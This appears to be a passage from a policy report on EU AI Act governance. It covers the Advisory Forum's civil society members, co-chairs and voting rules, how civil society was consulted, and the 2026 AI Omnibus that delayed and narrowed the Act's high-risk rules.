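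Other members from civil society include Zuzanna Warso of Open Future (2026) and Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI (2026). Muller served on the EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI, so she already knew EU policymaking well.

The Forum also includes a group whose main work is not technology. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) describes the network as the only Roma organisation selected. Its representative, Ana Rozanova, is its communications and campaigns manager and its contact for AI. ERGO Network argues that if only those who build, sell or use AI systems shape the rules, regulators may miss some of the worst harms or treat discrimination as a technical fault. The April signatories, who did not include ERGO Network, had made a similar argument about underrepresented groups.

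### Co-chairs and rules

The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, in Brussels and online, reaching the legal minimum of two a year. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the members elected two co-chairs, Lázaro Cabrera for non-commercial views and Catarina Santos Nunes for commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera is deputy director of CDT Europe and leads its work on fundamental rights in EU technology laws. Santos Nunes is chief operating and compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells software for predicting business outcomes.

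The election gave the non-commercial side an equal place in the Forum's leadership, regardless of its share of the members. It also gave a rights advocate direct access to the body that the April letter had described as hard to reach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's leaders took part in the AI Board's meeting two days after the election. The meeting discussed how the advisory bodies could work together, so their participation is not yet evidence of influence on any rule.

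The members also adopted rules of procedure. In July, ECNL had said that a lot would depend on these rules, on voting and on the make-up of working groups. It had sent recommendations to the Commission on behalf of human rights groups and public interest researchers, but its explainer does not describe them. The Commission's report of the November meeting says only that the rules provide a framework for the Forum's work and decisions. Outsiders would need to compare the recommendations with the rules to tell how much of ECNL's advice the Forum followed.

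ECNL cared about voting because the rules affect how many allies the non-profits need. If the 174 appointed members each have one vote and all take part, the 36 non-profits would need 52 allies to pass an opinion by simple majority. If an opinion needed two thirds of the votes, they could block it with 23 allies. If the rules let a minority attach its own view, they would need none. That right could be the most useful, because the Forum's opinions are not binding and an official who reads one can also weigh the dissent.

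The Commission expects forum members to attend plenaries, join sub-groups and write contributions. A group like ERGO Network, whose representative also runs its communications, will probably have to limit itself to a few topics, while a large company can send a specialist to each. The same imbalance had appeared during the drafting of the Code.

The AI Office also influenced what the Forum talked about. It suggested subjects on which it wanted advice, and the members discussed either AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), as well as the Forum's future work. Both subjects matter to consumers and rights groups, but the April signatories had singled out different ones, namely the bans, high-risk classification and fundamental rights duties.

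Uuk reports that the Commission was inviting feedback until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for one such duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment of high-risk systems. The AI Office had written the draft with input from the Fundamental Rights Agency. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention the template, so Forum members who want to change it may have to respond to the public consultation. The Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, which is hard to reconcile with ECNL's claim that the Forum is meant to "keep governments and corporations accountable".

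### Participation outside the Forum

The April signatories had based their third demand on the EU Civil Society Strategy, a recent Commission policy on how the EU should work with civil society groups. They asked the AI Office to apply the strategy's principles, particularly predictability and regularity, transparency, and inclusivity.

On 18 November 2026, the day of the AI Board's meeting, the Commission launched a Civil Society Platform under the strategy. The Brussels Times' *EU launches civil society forum amid fears of shrinking democratic freedoms* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from the EU and several countries hoping to join it will hold regular talks with the Commission. The subjects include civic space (the conditions that let people take part in public life), fundamental rights, democracy, equality and the rule of law.

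The Platform provides regular contact and, unlike the Advisory Forum, includes no companies. Iwańska and colleagues had recommended meetings of that kind in 2024. Virkkunen, whose portfolio includes technology, endorsed the Platform, and members could raise AI as a fundamental rights issue. But its announced remit covers neither the AI Act nor the AI Office, and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, opened its first meeting. The signatories had asked for measures to help them take part in implementing and enforcing the AI Act, and the Platform as launched does not meet that demand. A group that wants to comment on draft AI guidelines still has to use an open consultation, a seat on the Forum or its own contacts.

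## The AI Omnibus: delayed rules and who was consulted

The Advisory Forum first met on 19 June 2026, three days after the European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act. EDRi and its allies had opposed that amendment, the AI Omnibus, for almost a year. An omnibus is an EU law that changes several existing laws at once. In 2025 the Commission began proposing a series of them to "simplify" the rules for business, and by June that year governments were discussing whether to delay the AI Act, or "stop the clock" on it.

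### Two letters in 2025

ECNL, CDT's European office, BEUC and EDRi drafted a reply together, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), and sent it to three commissioners, including Virkkunen, on 9 July. The full list of signatories in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) has 43 organisations, among them AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, and nine individual experts. EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) counts all 52, while Stieffatre's article for Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, counts only the 43 organisations.

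The signatories asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, and to set up the Advisory Forum. They wanted any change to the Act to be based on an impact assessment and a public consultation. They saw no credible evidence that the law needed simplifying. They also argued that the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, had gone far beyond its stated aims.

Companies were asking for a delay because the technical standards were late, and the signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible. Companies employ most of the experts on the standards committee, but the letter cites no evidence that they slowed its work. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE blames the Act's novelty and complexity. The Commission had recently denied planning a pause, Stieffatre reported, but four months later it proposed one.

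The second letter, from 31 organisations, concerned national governments. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but almost none had done so, according to EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), published on 23 September. The organisations wanted governments to pass the necessary laws that year, fund the authorities properly and involve civil society in their work. They asked the Commission to use its oversight powers against governments that were late. The letter had little visible effect, since several countries were still setting up their authorities in February 2026. By then, the lack of authorities had become one of the main arguments for the delay that EDRi opposed.

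### The proposal and the case for delay

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, sets out the main changes. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI built into regulated products would apply twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. The proposal would also remove a registration duty, relax the duty to train staff who work with AI, and give mid-sized companies some of the concessions that the Act makes to small ones.

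DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include the largest US technology companies, made the fullest case for delaying the rules. According to its *AI omnibus* (2026), only a few European standards would be available by mid-2026, and several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027. Companies would then need about a year to build them into their products. Standards are voluntary, so a company could comply without them, but it would have to prove separately that it met each requirement, which is harder for a small firm with no legal department.

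This is a strong argument, and it had support beyond the big companies. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, backed linking the dates to the standards. According to Niestadt, Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also found the extension reasonable.

The Commission's savings estimate is less convincing. It estimated that the changes to the AI Act could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing the training duty. The delay would save between €68 million and €204 million, and the concessions to mid-sized companies €2.5 million. At the top of the range, the three add up to €429.25 million, which leaves only €0.25 million for the other changes. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the calculation overly simplistic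 and one-sided.

Corporate lobbying is a competing explanation for the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's text with industry papers. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, another technology trade association, had asked for a delay until at least twelve months after standards or guidance appeared. DIGITALEUROPE had also asked for an end to mandatory registration. The match on the delay is weak evidence of industry influence, because the standards were late and small-business associations also wanted more time. The match on registration is stronger evidence, because the Commission could expect to save companies so little by removing that duty.

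Legal scholars have questioned the omnibus for other reasons. Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) she argues that its problems lie in its design. A single set of standards has to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, and too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. A company waiting for a standard now may still be waiting in December 2027. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy and the Dynamics of AI* (2026), Casey and Colonna argue that the omnibus changes the basis of the Act's legitimacy by putting political and operational considerations ahead of legal and cultural ones.

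### Who the Commission consulted

The Commission planned five "reality check" discussions for the digital package, starting in mid-September 2025, on AI, cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity. Bertuzzi and Tar (2025) reported beforehand, in *‘Reality check’ discussions for digital amendments arranged by EU Commission*, that companies, civil society and trade groups would take part. But according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the Commission "primarily invited the private sector" and left civil society out.

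To check who had been consulted, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory requested the attendance lists on 16 October. The Commission extended its deadline to 27 November, eight days after it was expected to publish the proposal. Vranken protested that the public needed to know before then which interests the Commission had consulted, and the Commission replied with four attachments.

Corporate Europe Observatory later published figures for 22 reality checks across all policy areas. According to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), businesses made up 79% of participants on average. Seven meetings were for businesses only, and eight had no civil society participants. These figures make ECNL's account plausible, but an average across all policy areas cannot show who attended the meeting on AI.

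Part of the imbalance comes from the format, because reality checks are for "practitioners", the people who have to apply a law. A company that must document its hiring software fits that description more easily than an applicant the software rejected or a group representing such applicants. The Good Lobby adds that the meetings are exempt from the Commission's standard transparency rules.

The Commission's own list of consultations, in a presentation from the Council of the EU, is longer. It includes three public consultations, on AI, cybersecurity and data, a panel of small businesses, and an open call for evidence that ran for four weeks, from 16 September to 14 October. EDRi (2025) complained in its response to the call about "extremely short" timelines and reality checks aimed at industry. Niestadt also describes the consultations as quite brief. She reports that most respondents strongly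 supported simplification, but that NGOs and citizens disputed the need to move the high-risk dates. The Commission therefore heard the main objection before it published the proposal. Critics could not yet comment on the amendments themselves, because nobody outside the Commission had an official draft.

The complaint about the missing impact assessment is stronger. The Commission said it did not need one because the amendments were "technical in nature", and published a staff paper with cost estimates instead. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment when a proposal will have major effects or when the Commission can choose between policy options. It had options here, since it could have fixed the new dates or tied them to the standards, and could have shortened the registration form instead of abolishing it. The Jacques Delors Centre warned that weakening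 rights without a proper assessment could expose the law to court challenges.

DIGITALEUROPE disliked the process too. It wanted a separate, fast law to postpone the high-risk rules, so that lawmakers could take their time over everything else. Combining the two meant the whole package had to pass before August 2026. Negotiators settled the AI Omnibus in less than six months, while EU laws took about 20 months to negotiate on average between 2019 and 2024. DIGITALEUROPE hoped to use the extra time for deeper cuts, which EDRi would have opposed, but both thought lawmakers should spend longer examining the substance.

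EDRi and its allies also complained that the Commission had not made proper use of the Advisory Forum. The Forum did not yet exist, and applications had closed only nine weeks before the proposal. To consult it on the omnibus, the Commission would have had to start setting it up much earlier, as the July letter had urged. Even then, Article 67 would not have required the Commission to ask for the Forum's opinion.

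The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has criticised similar shortcuts in the preparation of other laws. In April 2025 eight civil society organisations complained about the sustainability omnibus, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning how the Commission prepared a legislative proposal* (2025). On 25 November, six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, Anjinho found maladministration in the preparation of the sustainability omnibus and two other laws, on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had not sufficiently justified treating them as urgent or documented why it departed from its normal rules, as The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* (2026) reports. The Commission sent what Anjinho called an "overall constructive reply" in February 2026, and she closed the sustainability case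 on 23 June.

None of these findings concerns the AI Omnibus. They apply to it only in part, because Anjinho criticised unexplained urgency, whereas the Commission defended the lack of an assessment for the Omnibus by calling the changes technical.

### Registration and the call to reject the law

A company that uses the Article 6 exemption to keep its product out of the high-risk rules has to record that decision in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement.

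On 10 February 2026, 52 organisations and eight individuals asked lawmakers to keep the requirement that companies register their exemptions in a database. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* lists EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and ECNL among the signatories, along with Norway's equality ombud, a public body. The signatories argued that without the database, authorities could not tell how many companies had exempted themselves, or notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another six. They also warned that careless companies could undercut careful ones, and that people affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge. They quoted the Commission's estimate that dropping the requirement would save each company 2.5 hours of work or €100.

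This campaign had the clearest result of the four. In March the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament's committees both restored a simpler version of the duty. ECNL credits civil society with stopping the deletion. The letter may well have helped, but the EU's data protection authorities had opposed the deletion three weeks earlier. The Economic and Social Committee and a European doctors' association also wanted some form of registration.

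On 15 April, just before negotiations between the institutions began, 41 organisations went further and called on lawmakers to reject the whole omnibus. EDRi (2026) lists AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL among the signatories. BEUC and CDT's European office, which had helped draft the July letter, did not sign the April call. The signatories objected to the lack of an impact assessment and to parts of all three institutions' positions. They criticised the Parliament in particular for wanting to change how the Act applies to products such as medical devices.

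The negotiators agreed on a final text on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, despite another appeal from EDRi to vote it down, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

### What the final law changed

Nine organisations, including EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL, published a joint analysis of the agreed text in June. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the text a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply", but acknowledges that lawmakers dropped some of the worst proposals.

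The dates are now fixed and no longer depend on the standards. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the original Act, it would have had to manage the software's risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight from 2 August 2026. It now has until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer. (The joint analysis gives 15 months and Raposo 17, but the dates make it 16.)

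For some applicants, the protection may come much later. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless someone substantially modifies them. If the company launches its software in November 2027, a private employer could go on using it for years without the high-risk safeguards. A public authority would have until August 2030 to make it comply. The preamble to the Commission's proposal extended the exemption to later copies of the same model, a change DIGITALEUROPE welcomed. The joint analysis and ECNL warn that companies now have a reason to rush products out before the deadline.

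AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, gets twelve extra months, until 2 August 2028. The Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to work AI requirements into the EU's separate machinery law. Negotiators made this change under pressure from industry and the German government. The title of the Commission's proposal listed amendments to the AI Act and an aviation law, and the title of the final version in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds the machinery regulation.

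ECNL says that industrial AI is now outside the scope of the AI Act. The joint analysis says more cautiously that protection will depend on future standards and on how the Commission adapts the machinery rules. Its main concern is that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also monitor workers, set their pace and allocate their tasks. The result is much narrower than DIGITALEUROPE's request for the same treatment of every regulated product.

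The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. EDRi and its co-authors expect some manufacturers to describe risky software as an efficiency tool.

A company that exempts itself must still register in the database, but the public entry no longer has to give the company's reasons or name the countries where it sells the system. A journalist could learn that a supplier of welfare software had exempted itself, but would have to ask the supplier or an authority why. Readers could no longer make the comparison between countries that the February letter described from the public entries alone.

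Several smaller changes also weaken oversight, according to the joint analysis:

- **Staff training.** Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- **Equality and human rights bodies.** They will get documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authorities. The preamble says that they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
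- **Sensitive data.** More companies may use data on matters such as health or ethnicity to look for bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. Safeguards such as deletion apply, but EDRi and its co-authors fear that this use will become routine.

The fundamental rights impact assessment remains, although some in industry wanted to remove it. Organisations can now refer to their data protection assessment where the two overlap. ECNL had recommended this, but the joint analysis warns that some organisations may use it to skip the wider questions about fundamental rights.

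Lawmakers also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Raposo calls the rule on intimate images a good one that closes a real gap.

EDRi and its co-authors agree that the harms are severe but object to how lawmakers added the bans. The Act already has a yearly review of prohibited practices, which would have allowed time to consult the people affected. They fear that vague wording about intimacy could lead companies to remove lawful material, including sexual health information and the work of sex workers. They also point out that lawmakers added these bans while still allowing emotion recognition in policing and migration, and the export of systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.
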